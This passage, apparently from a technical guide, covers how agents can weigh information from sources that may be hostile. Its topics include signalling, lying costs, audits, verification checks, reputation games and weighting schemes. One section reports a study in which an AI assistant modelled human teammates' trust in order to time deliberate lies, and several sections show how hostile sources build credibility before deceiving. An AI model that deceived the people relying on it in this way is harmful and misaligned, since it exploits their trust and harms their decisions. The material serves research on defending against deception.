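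An agent that uses a trust region can overestimate α somewhat and still do better than by not asking. In the example with evenly spread beliefs, a region designed for an α of 0.8 beats not asking as long as the true α is above 0.66, and a region designed for 0.99 does so as long as the true α is above 0.82. An agent that asks the same source repeatedly can also try to learn α from past answers, but a hostile source can counter this by answering honestly at first.

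The agent also has to know how well informed an honest source would be. With α at 0.8, it should read "certain" as 80% if honest sources always know the answer, but as 67% if their beliefs are evenly spread. If their beliefs are evenly spread and the agent uses 80% anyway, its average loss in the worst case is 0.236, compared with 0.225 if it uses 67% and 0.25 if it doesn't ask.

Honest sources can also be wrong about their own accuracy. Dworczak and Smolin assume that when an honest source reports 70%, the event happens 70% of the time. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that a weaker condition can be enough. If forecasts are right on average within each group of forecasts that leads to the same decision, an agent can safely act on them as reported. Otherwise, the agent should plan for the worst probabilities consistent with what it knows about the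 forecaster's errors.

When an agent asks a source several questions, whatever makes the source hostile on one may make it hostile on the next. Suppose α is 0.8, honest sources always know the answer and hostile ones always lie. If each of ten answers had a separate 20% chance of being hostile, the chance that all ten were false would be about one in ten million. If the source is either honest throughout or hostile throughout, that chance is 20%. The average number of false answers is two in both cases, so an agent whose losses simply add up expects the same total loss. But an agent that can survive a few false answers and not ten faces a much greater risk in the second case.

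Asking the same question again has the same weakness. An agent that starts from even odds and treats three matching answers as independent multiplies the odds by 4 each time and ends up 98% sure. If one source gave all three answers, the agent should still be only 80% sure. A second source helps only if it isn't likely to be hostile whenever the first one is.

Honesty may also depend on the question. A source that is honest 95% of the time could be hostile on the 5% of questions where a lie does the most damage. The relevant α is the one for the question at hand, and a record of honest answers to easy or unimportant questions may be weak evidence of it.

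## Costs, penalties and checks that make lying unprofitable

An agent that can't tell how honest its source is can sometimes make lying unprofitable. It can rely on messages that cost more to send when they are false, punish the lies it finds, or ask only for answers it can check.

### Signals that cost weak sources more

In Michael Spence's 1973 model, employers can use education to identify able workers even if it teaches nothing, because able workers find it easier. The same reasoning applies to a freelancer's written proposal. Suppose a job is worth $200 to an employer if an able worker does it and $100 if a weak one does, and the employer pays what it expects the work to be worth. Each point of quality in a proposal costs an able worker $10 of effort and a weak worker $25.

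If employers pay $200 to anyone whose proposal scores at least s points, and $100 to everyone else, reaching s is worth $100 to both kinds of worker. Only the able ones will do it if

10s ≤ 100 ≤ 25s

so s has to be between 4 and 10. The cheapest such signal is 4 points, which costs an able worker $40 and leaves $160. The signal works because the two costs differ. If a point cost everyone $25, a proposal good enough to deter weak workers would leave able ones with nothing to gain.

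Signalling can also be wasteful. If 70% of workers are able, employers who couldn't tell workers apart would pay everyone $170, and able and less able workers would both earn more than they do with signalling. But an able worker can't simply stop signalling if employers take a plain proposal as a sign of low ability.

A writing tool that makes proposals cheaper for everyone can make it more expensive for able workers to distinguish themselves. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a point to $4 for able workers and $5 for weak ones. Deterring weak workers now takes 20 points, which cost an able worker $80, twice as much as before. If employers can't tell proposals apart above 10 points, a weak worker can match the best for $50, and proposals no longer separate the two groups. If the tool makes perfect proposals free, everyone sends one, and employers can't learn from them who is able.

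*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) reports the same effect in a model where AI providers choose their technology and prices. When imitation gets easier, able workers need higher-quality writing to set themselves apart, so they buy more assistance. A provider can therefore profit from improving its tool for weak workers even when only able workers pay for it. Able workers can also offer evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. In the separating outcome least costly to them, they use the trial first and spend more on writing only if the trial is too short to deter imitators.

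Two studies of the freelancing site Freelancer.com suggest that AI has weakened written signals in practice. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) scored how closely proposals for coding jobs matched the job posts. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on bids of $30 to $250. Afterwards this advantage shrank sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. They also used a model fitted to the earlier data to simulate a market with no written signals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

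*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied a tool that the site launched in April 2023, which wrote a tailored cover letter in one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so the tool may not explain the whole decline. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, wages or completed jobs over the next five months. The simulation had predicted only modest changes in hiring and wages, even for a market where proposals had lost all their value.

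### Lies that cost more the bigger they are

A contractor's agent that pads an estimate may have to forge supporting figures, and a bigger exaggeration takes more forging or risks a bigger penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds such a cost to the game in which a source with bias b reports a number. If the source reports r when the state is ω, it loses an extra k(r − ω)²:

Source's payoff = −(a − ω − b)² − k(r − ω)²

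When k is 1, a lie costs the source as much as an action that misses its ideal by the same distance.

Suppose the querying agent can undo the exaggeration exactly, so that it chooses ω. The source would still like an action that is higher by b. Raising its report slightly raises the action by about the same amount, which gains it 2b per unit and costs it 2k(r − ω) per unit. The gain and the cost balance when

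r − ω = b/k

With b = 0.12 and k = 1, the source adds about 0.12 to most reports and the querying agent subtracts it. Near the bottom of the scale the exaggeration is smaller, and in state 0 the source tells the truth. When lying carried no penalty, the exaggeration and the discount kept growing, but here they stop because the penalty rises with the size of the lie. The source keeps exaggerating, and incurring the penalty, even though the agent isn't fooled, because if it truthfully reported 0.50, the agent would still apply the discount and choose about 0.38.

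Near the top of the scale, the source can't exaggerate as much as it would need to. In state 0.95 it would have to report 1.07, but the highest possible report is 1. In the equilibrium that the paper analyses, the source reports 1 in every state above about 0.83, and the agent chooses the average of those states, 0.92. At the cutoff, the source is indifferent between reporting 0.95, which gets an action of 0.83, and reporting 1, which gets 0.92, because the benefit of the higher action equals the extra cost of the bigger lie. A higher cost of lying shrinks the range of states in which the source reports 1 but never eliminates it.

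Even so, the querying agent learns far more than it does from cheap talk. Its expected squared error is about 0.0004, compared with 0.035 for the best cheap talk at the same bias. With k at only 0.25, it learns every state below 0.56 exactly and its error is 0.007, compared with 0.012 when the source decides up to a cap. The paper's calculations show that once k reaches 0.25, asking the source also beats letting it decide without a cap, whatever the bias.

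When k is zero, lying costs nothing and the model becomes cheap talk. As k approaches zero, almost every source claims to be near the top, and reports convey only as much information as in a cheap-talk equilibrium. As k grows without limit, reports approach the truth. If sources can also stay silent for free, an infinite cost of lying turns the model into verifiable disclosure, as with the boxes of apples.

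Investigating is most useful for the highest reports, because only those are ambiguous. In *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) model a querying agent that gathers noisy evidence about which part of the ambiguous range the state is in.

### Fines and lie detectors

Suppose a successful lie gains the source G more than the truth would. A check exposes the lie with probability d, and the source then loses that gain and pays a fine F. Lying doesn't pay if

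(1 − d)G ≤ dF, or equivalently d ≥ G/(G + F)

In the earlier market, a seller with a bad product earns $6 from a successful lie and nothing from the truth. If a check exposes one lie in five, the fine has to be at least $24 to make lying unprofitable. If the buyer's agent can collect at most $10, perhaps from a deposit, the check has to expose at least 37.5% of lies. Lost future business can take the place of a fine. A hostile source may still lie and accept the fine if it values harming the buyer enough.

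False alarms limit how large a fine can be. Suppose the check exposes 20% of lies but also accuses 15% of honest sellers. An honest seller with a good product earns $4 when the check clears it. With a $24 fine, it would lose an average of 20 cents (0.85 × $4 − 0.15 × $24) and would do better to leave the market. A smaller fine wouldn't stop the liars. For any fine to stop them without driving out honest sellers, this check could accuse at most one in seven honest sellers.

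A lie detector can help even if liars aren't fined, because its alarm helps the buyer tell false claims from true ones. Suppose every seller in the market says "high", and a detector flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. Out of 100 sellers, 36 with good products and 12 with bad ones trigger no alarm. The buyer's agent should buy from all 48, for an average gain of 96 cents per seller approached. The dishonest sellers also gain, because a fifth of them now make a sale, whereas without the detector the agent would buy from nobody.

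*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) analyses a detector in a game with more sharply opposed interests. There are two states, and the source always wants the querying agent to pick the wrong one. Complete honesty is impossible in equilibrium. If one state is much more likely than the other, the agent ignores both the message and the detector. Otherwise the source mixes truth with lies, and the agent usually believes messages the detector passes and disbelieves those it flags.

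The table applies their results to three detectors, assuming that the states are equally likely and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Each detector's alarm rate is 60 percentage points higher for lies than for true messages.

| Lies that set off the alarm | True messages that set off the alarm | Share of messages that are true | Wrong actions by the querying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 25% |
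| 80% | 20% | 20–80% | 20% |
| 70% | 10% | 25% | 25% |

If the aim is to get true messages, missed lies are a more serious error than false alarms. A detector that rarely misses a lie leads the source to tell the truth most of the time, even if it raises many false alarms. But this honesty doesn't improve the querying agent's decisions, because the agent can learn as much from a source that lies 75% of the time as from one that is truthful 75% of the time. In Pawlick and colleagues' numerical experiments, the agent did best when the detector missed lies as often as it raised false alarms. Once the agent follows its equilibrium rule, its error rate is the same whatever message the source sends.

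The source can gain from an accurate detector if the querying agent would otherwise ignore the detector and take the action that is worst for the source. Pawlick and colleagues give an example from network security. The source is a defender who hides decoy computers among real ones and can disguise either kind, and the querying agent is an attacker. When 10% of the machines are decoys and the detector is poor, the attacker ignores the evidence and attacks every machine. A better detector makes the attacker rely on the evidence, which sometimes leads it to leave a real machine alone. But when 40% of the machines are decoys, the defender does best against the poorest detector.

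### Audits that cost money

Checking every claim can cost more than the lies would. Suppose an audit costs the querying agent $1 and always exposes a lie, while believing a lie costs the agent $4. The source gains $6 if the agent believes its lie and pays a $24 fine if an audit exposes it. The table gives the source's payoff first.

| | Agent audits | Agent trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Source is honest | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
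| Source lies | −24, −1 | 6, −4 |

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the agent always audits, the source is honest and the audits waste money. But if the agent stops auditing, the source always lies, which makes audits worthwhile again. In equilibrium, both choose at random, and each side's probabilities leave the other with nothing to gain by switching.

Let λ be the probability that the source lies. Trusting it costs the agent 4λ on average and auditing costs 1, so the agent is indifferent between them when λ is 1/4. Let p be the probability of an audit. Lying earns the source 6(1 − p) − 24p on average. Honesty earns it 0, so the source is indifferent between lying and honesty when p is 1/5.

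The lying rate is therefore the cost of an audit divided by the loss from believing a lie, so it doesn't depend on the source's gains. The audit rate depends only on the source's gain and the fine. If the fine rises to $54, the agent audits 10% of claims instead of 20%, but the source still lies 25% of the time. If the cost of an audit falls to 40 cents, the source lies only 10% of the time and the audit rate stays at 20%.

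The higher fine doesn't save the agent money, because its average loss is $1 either way. The agent would lose much less if it committed in advance to auditing slightly more than 20% of claims. Lying would then lose the source money, and the agent would spend only about 20 cents per claim, or about 10 cents with the $54 fine. But the agent would have to keep auditing a source it expects to be honest.

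An audit can also examine a random part of a long answer. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, applies this to companies that sell access to an AI model and could save money by secretly running a cheaper one. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. It then has to prove that randomly chosen pieces of the computation match that model, without revealing the model itself. If a fraction σ of the pieces is wrong, n samples catch at least one of them with probability

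1 − (1 − σ)ⁿ

Ten samples miss the problem about once in a thousand times if half of the pieces are wrong, but 90% of the time if only 1% are wrong. In the 1% case, a 95% chance of catching the problem takes 299 samples. With Song's default settings, the guarantee covers only cheating that affects at least half of the computation.

### Answers that are easier to check than to produce

For some questions, a check can make even one small error easy to find. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a well-known example in 1977. Suppose a source claims that multiplying two n × n matrices A and B gives the matrix C. Multiplying them in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. The querying agent can instead choose a random list r of n zeros and ones, and test whether

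A(Br) = Cr

Computing each side only requires multiplying matrices by a single column, so the whole test takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, that is three million instead of a billion.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the source reports a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If r is (0, 1), then Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so the check fails and reveals the error. The choice (1, 1) also reveals it, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) don't, because they multiply the column containing the wrong number by zero. A random choice among these four vectors therefore catches the error half the time.

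The check passes a false answer with probability at most 1/2. Let D = AB − C. If the answer is false, D has at least one nonzero entry. The answer passes only if Dr is zero in every row, including the row with that entry. With all the other random digits fixed, changing the digit that multiplies this entry from 0 to 1 changes the row's total, so at most one of the two equally likely values can make the total zero.

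A false answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds with fresh random digits. The agent doesn't need to know the source's bias or how likely it is to be hostile. But it has to choose the digits after it receives the answer, because a source that knew them could design an error that passes.

The same idea now lets small computers check large AI models. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), an untrusted server did the matrix multiplications for Llama 4, an open model with 400 billion parameters, while a user's computer checked them and did the remaining steps. Language models mostly multiply a matrix by a single column, which takes as much work to check with the original test as to compute. *Maverick* therefore encodes the model in advance with an error-correcting code that spreads any wrong number across many positions, so that checking a few random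 positions is enough to expose it. A laptop without a separate graphics processor, which couldn't run the model by itself, produced 7 to 15 checked tokens (short pieces of text) per second.

### Questioning a more powerful source

*Interactive proofs* extend this idea from checking an answer to questioning the source. A verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited computing power and may be lying. The questions must let an honest prover convince the verifier of a true claim, while leaving any prover only a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

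Suppose a source claims that two large network diagrams have different structures, so that no renaming of the computers turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one diagram at random, shuffles the names and asks which diagram it started from. If the structures differ, a powerful enough source can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either diagram, so the source can only guess, however much computing power it has, and is right half the time. If the verifier repeats the test with a new random choice each time, a source making a false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly twenty times in a row. The verifier never has to compare the diagrams itself.

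Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for a verifier that makes mistakes, such as a person checking a language model's argument. Suppose each check, done properly, exposes a false claim half the time, and the verifier wants at most a 5% chance of accepting one. A perfect verifier needs five checks. A verifier that does each check correctly only 90% of the time needs six. Its guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is then only 53%, even if the source answers every question properly. At 99% reliability, the verifier needs five checks, and the guaranteed chance is 95%.

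Not every question has a suitable check. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the claim must have a definite truth value, and each check must have a known chance of exposing a falsehood however the source responds. A sensible follow-up question about an argument may have no such known chance, so a good answer to it doesn't count as evidence. Questions of taste or value fall outside for lack of a definite answer. (In debate, a second AI system looks for flaws in the first one's argument, but that brings in another source with its own motives.)

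A check can also verify the wrong thing. An organizer can confirm that a conference schedule matches the records of when speakers are free, but not that the records are right. A proof assistant can verify a formal theorem that doesn't match the informal claim someone wanted to prove. Merbaum and colleagues' checks show that a particular model produced an answer, but the answer may still be false. Song's guarantee explicitly doesn't cover whether anything the model got from outside tools is true.

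Agents often ask each other about facts that only the agent being asked has seen. For example, a buyer's agent can't determine by calculation whether the product in a seller's warehouse works, so someone has to test it.

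## Reputation over repeated queries, and its exploitation

A buyer's agent that can't test a product before paying still finds out afterwards whether the seller told the truth. If it buys from the same seller repeatedly, it can adjust its trust after each sale, so a seller that wants to be believed next time has a reason to be honest now. A seller that plans to cheat later also has a reason to be honest now, so a clean record is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks.

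### Telling the truth now to lie later

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies an agent that doesn't know its source's motives. Honest sources in the model always tell the truth. Hostile ones want the agent to get things wrong, but they sometimes tell the truth so that the agent will believe them later. A source becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and a hostile source may at some point benefit from using that credibility to deceive the agent.

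A two-round version can be solved by hand. Each round repeats the earlier squared-loss example, where the state is 0 or 1 and the agent picks a number. The loss is multiplied by that round's stake. The source knows the state, and a hostile source gains whatever the agent loses. The agent starts out thinking the source is honest with probability 0.6, and it sees the true state after each round.

In the second round, a hostile source has no further reason to protect its reputation. If the agent thinks the source is honest with probability λ > ½, a hostile source always lies. The agent picks λ after "1" and 1 − λ after "0", so it loses λ² times the stake when the source lies. If the agent has caught the source lying before, it ignores the answer and loses ¼ of the stake.

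Now take the first round, with a stake of 1, and let p be the overall probability that the first answer is true. The agent picks p after "1", so a hostile source gains p² from a lie and (1 − p)² from the truth. The difference is 2p − 1. But a true answer raises the probability of honesty from 0.6 to 0.6/p, which makes the second lie more damaging. If the second stake is k times the first, a hostile source prefers to lie at once when

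2p − 1 > k × (0.36/p² − 0.25)

If hostile sources always lie in the first round, p is 0.6 and the condition becomes 0.2 > 0.75k, so lying at once is best when k is below about 0.27. If they never lie in the first round, p is 1 and the condition becomes 1 > 0.11k, so waiting is best only when k is above about 9.1. Between these values, a hostile source lies at a rate that makes lying and telling the truth earn it the same amount. With equal stakes, p is about 0.72, so a hostile source lies about 70% of the time.

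| Second stake, relative to the first | Chance that a hostile source lies in round one | Probability of honesty after a true first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 70% | 83% |
| 3 | 35% | 70% |
| 10 | 0% | 60% |

In the last row, the agent learns nothing from a true first answer, because a hostile source would have given it too. If the agent takes that answer as proof of honesty and fully believes the second answer, it loses an average of 4 in the second round (a 40% chance of losing 10). It would lose 2.5 by not asking and 2.4 by keeping its original 60% confidence.

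Asking the same source again still helps an agent that reads the record correctly. With equal stakes, the agent's average loss over the two rounds is 0.37, compared with 0.48 if it asked a different stranger each time. A hostile source has to do less damage than it could in the first round or risk exposure before the second.

The agent may also be able to choose how to divide the stakes between the two questions. If the stakes must add up to 2, its loss is lowest when the second is about 1.4 times the first, though an even split is almost as good. Making the second stake ten times the first raises the loss to 0.44. A wrong answer to a test question with a tiny stake does little harm, but a hostile source will answer that question correctly.

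Starting small works better when the doubt is about the querying agent. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, give the example of a manufacturer that knows the demand for its product and recommends a price to a retailer. The retailer may secretly prefer a price higher by b. If it ever acts on that preference, the manufacturer stops giving it useful information. Acting on it now gains the retailer b² times the current stake but loses it the next piece of information, which is worth a quarter of the next stake. The gain equals the loss when each stake is 4b² times the one before. With b = 1 and three rounds, about 5% of the total stake goes into the first round, 19% into the second and 76% into the third. Atakan and colleagues find this pattern when the possible bias is large and the retailer's initial reputation is poor.

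### Lies that pass for mistakes

In the two-round game, one false answer exposes a hostile source because honest sources never make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to sources whose own information is unreliable. Its sources are insiders and financial gurus whose announcements move prices. Since an honest guru is sometimes wrong, a dishonest one can mislead investors repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

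Suppose honest sources are right 90% of the time. A hostile source has the same information but reverses one answer in ten, so it is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Each wrong answer multiplies the odds that the source is honest by 0.10/0.18, or 0.56, and each right answer multiplies them by 0.90/0.82, or 1.10. Even an agent that knows these rates needs more than 110 answers on average to lower the probability that the source is honest from 60% to 5%, and about eleven of those answers will be lies.

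Eleven lies among 110 unimportant answers may do little harm, but a hostile source can save its lies for the questions with the highest stakes. An agent should therefore compare a source's error rate on important questions with its rate on the rest, since honest mistakes are less likely to cluster where they do the most harm. However, important questions may also be harder, and there may be too few of them for a reliable comparison.

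A source's current reputation also affects how much it gains from honesty. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, found that a biased adviser lies most when its reputation is very good or very bad, because one more answer then hardly changes that reputation. The adviser gains more from honesty when its reputation is in between.

Scores that forget old answers make all this easier. Amini, Bayiz and colleagues (2024), in *How Media Competition Fuels the Spread of Misinformation*, modelled a news source's credibility as a running average:

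new score = m × old score + (1 − m) × (1 if the latest report was true, 0 if it was false)

When m is 0.9, the score of a source that lies in every tenth report ends up cycling between about 0.85 and 0.94. A querying agent that trusts any source scoring above 0.8 will therefore go on trusting this source indefinitely.

### Honest sources that avoid suspicious answers

Concern for reputation can also make an honest source lie. In one of Morris's examples, an investor asks a financial adviser how much of a risky asset to buy. The adviser may share the investor's interests, or may want to sell surplus stock and so always prefer a larger purchase.

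Suppose the asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and the adviser's information is right 75% of the time. The investor puts the probability that the adviser is honest at 60%. A biased adviser who cares equally about this decision and the next always says "buy", so the investor can be sure that an adviser who says "don't buy" is honest. If the adviser says "buy" and the asset does badly, the probability of honesty falls to 27%. An honest adviser who says "buy" loses reputation even if the asset does well, because honest advisers say "buy" less often than biased ones do. In that case the probability falls to 53%.

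When an honest adviser has good news about the asset, saying "buy" lowers the investor's expected squared loss on the current decision by 0.23 but raises it on the next one by 0.015, because the investor will give the adviser's later advice less weight. If the next decision is more than about 15 times as important as this one, the adviser does better to say "don't buy", even though its only aim is to help the investor.

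When honest advisers avoid saying "buy", the word becomes a stronger sign of bias, and "don't buy" becomes weaker evidence about the asset. A false "don't buy" then does less immediate harm, so honest advisers have even less reason to tell the truth. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough compared with the current one, the first round of advice conveys no information.

The investor might do better by promising to forget the adviser's first answer. Remembering it can restrain a biased adviser and helps the investor learn whom to trust, but it also gives an honest adviser a reason to lie. The net effect depends on the stakes. When the first decision matters more to the investor than the second, there is an equilibrium in which honest advisers tell the truth and remembering helps.

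Morris's result depends on the kind of bias the investor suspects. In Sobel's model, the hostile source wants the wrong action in each state, so no answer is suspicious in itself and a true answer never damages an honest source's reputation. Reputation can also support honesty in Morris's model if advisers can prove afterwards what they knew. An AI adviser might be able to do this by keeping a tamper-proof record of its evidence, but not for judgements it can't trace to specific evidence. Concern for reputation also doesn't always push advisers towards the safe answer. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, found that in some circumstances unbiased experts deliberately take the suspicious position to improve their reputation.

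### Weighting sources by their past accuracy

The calculations above need a probability that the source is honest. An agent with several sources and regular feedback doesn't need this probability if it uses *multiplicative weights*, a family of algorithms that includes Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority method (1989).

Every source starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the agent picks a source at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follows its advice. It then finds out how much each source's advice would have cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies that source's weight by

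e^(−η × loss)

The number η sets how quickly the agent reacts. For N sources and T rounds, a good choice is √(8 ln N / T). With 10 sources and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136, so a complete mistake reduces a source's weight by 13%, and ten of them reduce it by about three quarters.

However the sources behave, the agent's expected total loss exceeds that of the best single source by at most

√(T ln N / 2)

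With 10 sources and 1,000 rounds, the agent's total loss exceeds that of the best source by at most about 34 on average. If the agent would have lost 50 by always following the best source, it loses no more than 84 on average.

The proof follows the total weight of all the sources, which starts at N. Let L be the agent's expected total loss and L* the best source's loss. The best source ends with a weight of e^(−ηL*), so the total can't finish below that. Meanwhile, whenever the agent expects to lose ℓ in a round, the total weight shrinks to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous size. (The second term allows for the spread of losses among the sources.) After T rounds,

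e^(−ηL*) ≤ N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

With the recommended η, each term on the right is about 17.

The proof doesn't depend on why a source was wrong, so the sources can be hostile, work together and know the algorithm, as long as they don't know the agent's random choice before they answer. Every harmful lie lowers a source's weight, and the less weight a source has, the less harm it can do. But the agent has to learn the truth after each round, and it needs at least one source worth following. If all ten sources are bad, matching the best of them still leaves the agent with bad answers.

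If an agent asks for probabilities and its loss is the squared error, it can get a better bound. When it uses the weighted average of the reports and sets η to ½, its excess loss is at most 2 ln N (about 4.6 for ten sources), however many rounds it plays.

Neither guarantee protects a single important decision. Suppose nine sources are honest but wrong 5% of the time, and the tenth is hostile but tells the truth for 999 rounds before lying in round 1,000. By then each honest source has made about 50 mistakes, and its weight has fallen to about 0.001. The hostile source has 99% of the total weight, so the agent will almost certainly follow it.

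If the last round has the same stake as the others, the agent loses 1 and the guarantee easily holds. With only one error in 1,000 rounds, the hostile source is even the best of the ten. If the last stake is 100 times larger, we have to divide all the losses by 100 to fit them onto a scale from 0 to 1, and the allowed excess becomes 3,400 in the original units. The agent can't lose more than 1,099 in total, so the guarantee doesn't limit its losses. For such a decision, the agent needs either an independent check or a limit on how far any one answer can move it, such as a trust region.

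### An AI assistant that learned when to lie

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026) describes an assistant that modelled its teammates' trust and used the model to decide when to mislead them. The experiment had 25 teams, each with three university students and the assistant. Each team answered 25 trivia questions.

In every round, the students first answered alone. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to members with the right answer, and everyone learned that answer before the next round. The assistant was right 75% of the time in the first ten rounds, then tried to lower the team's score in the remaining 15.

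The researchers tested two models of trust. One came from psychology and counted each member's past successes and failures. If the two count equally, average trust in this model is

(1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

so seven right answers and three wrong ones give 8/12, or 67%. The other was a small neural network that predicted how the students would divide their points, using the current answers and each member's accuracy over the last five rounds. With either model, the assistant compared the likely effects of lying and telling the truth over the coming rounds. When it lied, it backed the most accurate student so far, provided that student was wrong. The lie then had a trusted person's support.

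Teams scored lower in the attack rounds than in the first ten. The drop was statistically significant for the 13 teams that faced the neural-network version (p < 0.01), but not for the 12 that faced the psychological one (p = 0.12). Papernotes' *Learning to Lie*, a summary of the conference version, puts the drops at 24% and 15%, respectively.

These comparisons overstate the effect of lying alone. In the first ten rounds the teams had an assistant that was right three times out of four, so part of the drop came from losing its good answers. No group played the last 15 rounds without an assistant, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the teams would have been better off not asking. The neural-network version did significantly more damage than the other (p < 0.05), which suggests that a better model of trust makes a more effective liar, but the two versions also had somewhat different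 goals and faced different teams.

Under the neural-network attack, the students gave the assistant's answers steadily fewer points (p < 0.001), but they didn't learn to give more to their best player or fewer to their worst. Musaffar and colleagues concluded that people learned to distrust the assistant only after it had done significant harm.

The researchers then replayed the recorded games to four language models from 2024 and early 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. They gave each model the players' past results, chat and current answers, but not the questions, and had it divide the points itself. They warned each model in its instructions that some teammates might be giving wrong answers on purpose.

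Despite the warning, all four models scored significantly lower in the attack rounds, with p < 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini and p < 0.01 for the others. Scores dropped most for o3-mini and R1, the two models that reason step by step. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may amplify an early error, but also note that these models had more room to drop because they did best before the attack. Over all 25 rounds, R1 did slightly better than the human teams and the other three models did slightly worse.

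The assistant had planned its lies around the students' trust, not the models', so the replay doesn't measure how much harm an attacker could do by adapting to a language model. The models are also old now. How they used the record may be more informative. GPT-4o-mini did about as well with the last three rounds as with the full history, and noticeably better when it could read the chat. A source that alternates between helping and lying can easily exploit an agent that relies mainly on recent results.

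### New names and changed models

A bad reputation only hurts a source that has to keep its name. Suppose 90 of 100 sources are honest, and each source answers 100 questions a year. The honest ones keep the same name all year, while the hostile ones lie every time and take a new name after each lie. Of the year's new names, 90 belong to honest sources and 1,000 to hostile ones. A new name therefore has only about an 8% chance of belonging to an honest source, even though 90% of the sources are honest.

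Querying agents therefore have to distrust newcomers, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Charging for each new name can help. In the earlier market, where a successful lie about a bad product earned $6, a $6 fee would remove the profit from cheating one buyer and disappearing. An honest seller, who earns $4 per sale, would recover the fee with the second sale. The fee wouldn't stop a seller from building a good reputation before cheating, or a hostile source willing to pay to do harm.

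The guarantee for multiplicative weights is also at risk when anyone can register new names freely. An attacker that registers 990 names alongside ten real sources starts with 99% of the weight. If all the names are present from the beginning, the limit on excess loss over 1,000 rounds rises only from 34 to 59, because the false names lose weight as their reports prove wrong. But if new names can join at any time with as much weight as established sources, the attacker can add new false names in every round and the guarantee fails. Late arrivals should therefore start with a very small share of the weight.

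An agent cannot safely rely on other agents' recommendations in place of a source's track record. In *Theoretical Modeling of Communication Dynamics*, Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2021) simulated agents that exchanged claims about one another's honesty. Agents that were manipulative, or that tried to dominate conversations or destroy others' reputations, could raise their own reputations at others' expense. A source could also use multiple identities to recommend itself.

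The opposite problem arises when the name stays the same but the source changes. A provider can update the model behind a service, edit its instructions or connect it to new tools, and an attacker can take over the service. The past record then comes from a system that no longer exists. If an agent is 99% sure that the old version was honest, and thinks an update has a 10% chance of making an honest version unreliable, its trust should fall to about 89% after the update, even before it sees a bad answer.

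Multiplicative weights can be slow to adjust to such a change. Suppose one of ten sources is always right for 500 rounds, while the others are wrong half the time. The first source then turns hostile and is always wrong, while the others are always right. With η at 0.136, the hostile source keeps most of the weight for more than 230 further rounds. The guarantee still holds because it is relative to the best single source over the whole period, and each of the other nine made 250 mistakes.

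The agent can respond faster if it takes 0.1% of the total weight after every round and divides it equally among the sources, so that no source falls too far behind to recover. In this example, the nine good sources then overtake the hostile one after about 30 rounds instead of more than 230. That is still 30 rounds of bad advice, so it is better to know in advance that a source will change. If a provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, as in Song's audits, the agent can detect a replacement and start a new record. However, a commitment to the model alone doesn't cover its instructions, and new instructions may be enough to make an honest source hostile.

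## Asking several sources

An agent may learn much more by asking two sources the same question than by asking one, because a source that exaggerates risks contradicting the other. Whether that risk keeps the sources honest depends mainly on the directions of their biases.

### Two sources, one number

The contractor's agent wants a budget 0.12 above the right one. Suppose a rival has the same bias, both know the right budget and report at the same time, and the client's agent sets the budget at the lower report. If the right budget is 0.50 and one source reports it, the other can't raise the budget by reporting 0.62, and reporting less than 0.50 would lower it, which neither source wants. Neither source therefore gains by lying if the other tells the truth.

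But if the two agree beforehand to report 0.62, both get what they want. Speaking in turn has the same effect without any secret agreement, because a source that hears its rival report 0.62 has no reason to correct it. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) proves that no equilibrium reveals everything when sources speak in turn. Consulting both sources is never worthwhile if they lean the same way, but always is if they lean in opposite directions. In the latter case, a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

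In theory, opposed sources that report at the same time can also reveal the state fully. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that they can do so whenever the sizes of their biases add up to no more than half the length of the scale. Two sources with biases of +0.25 and −0.25 could therefore together reveal every state, though each alone would convey nothing.

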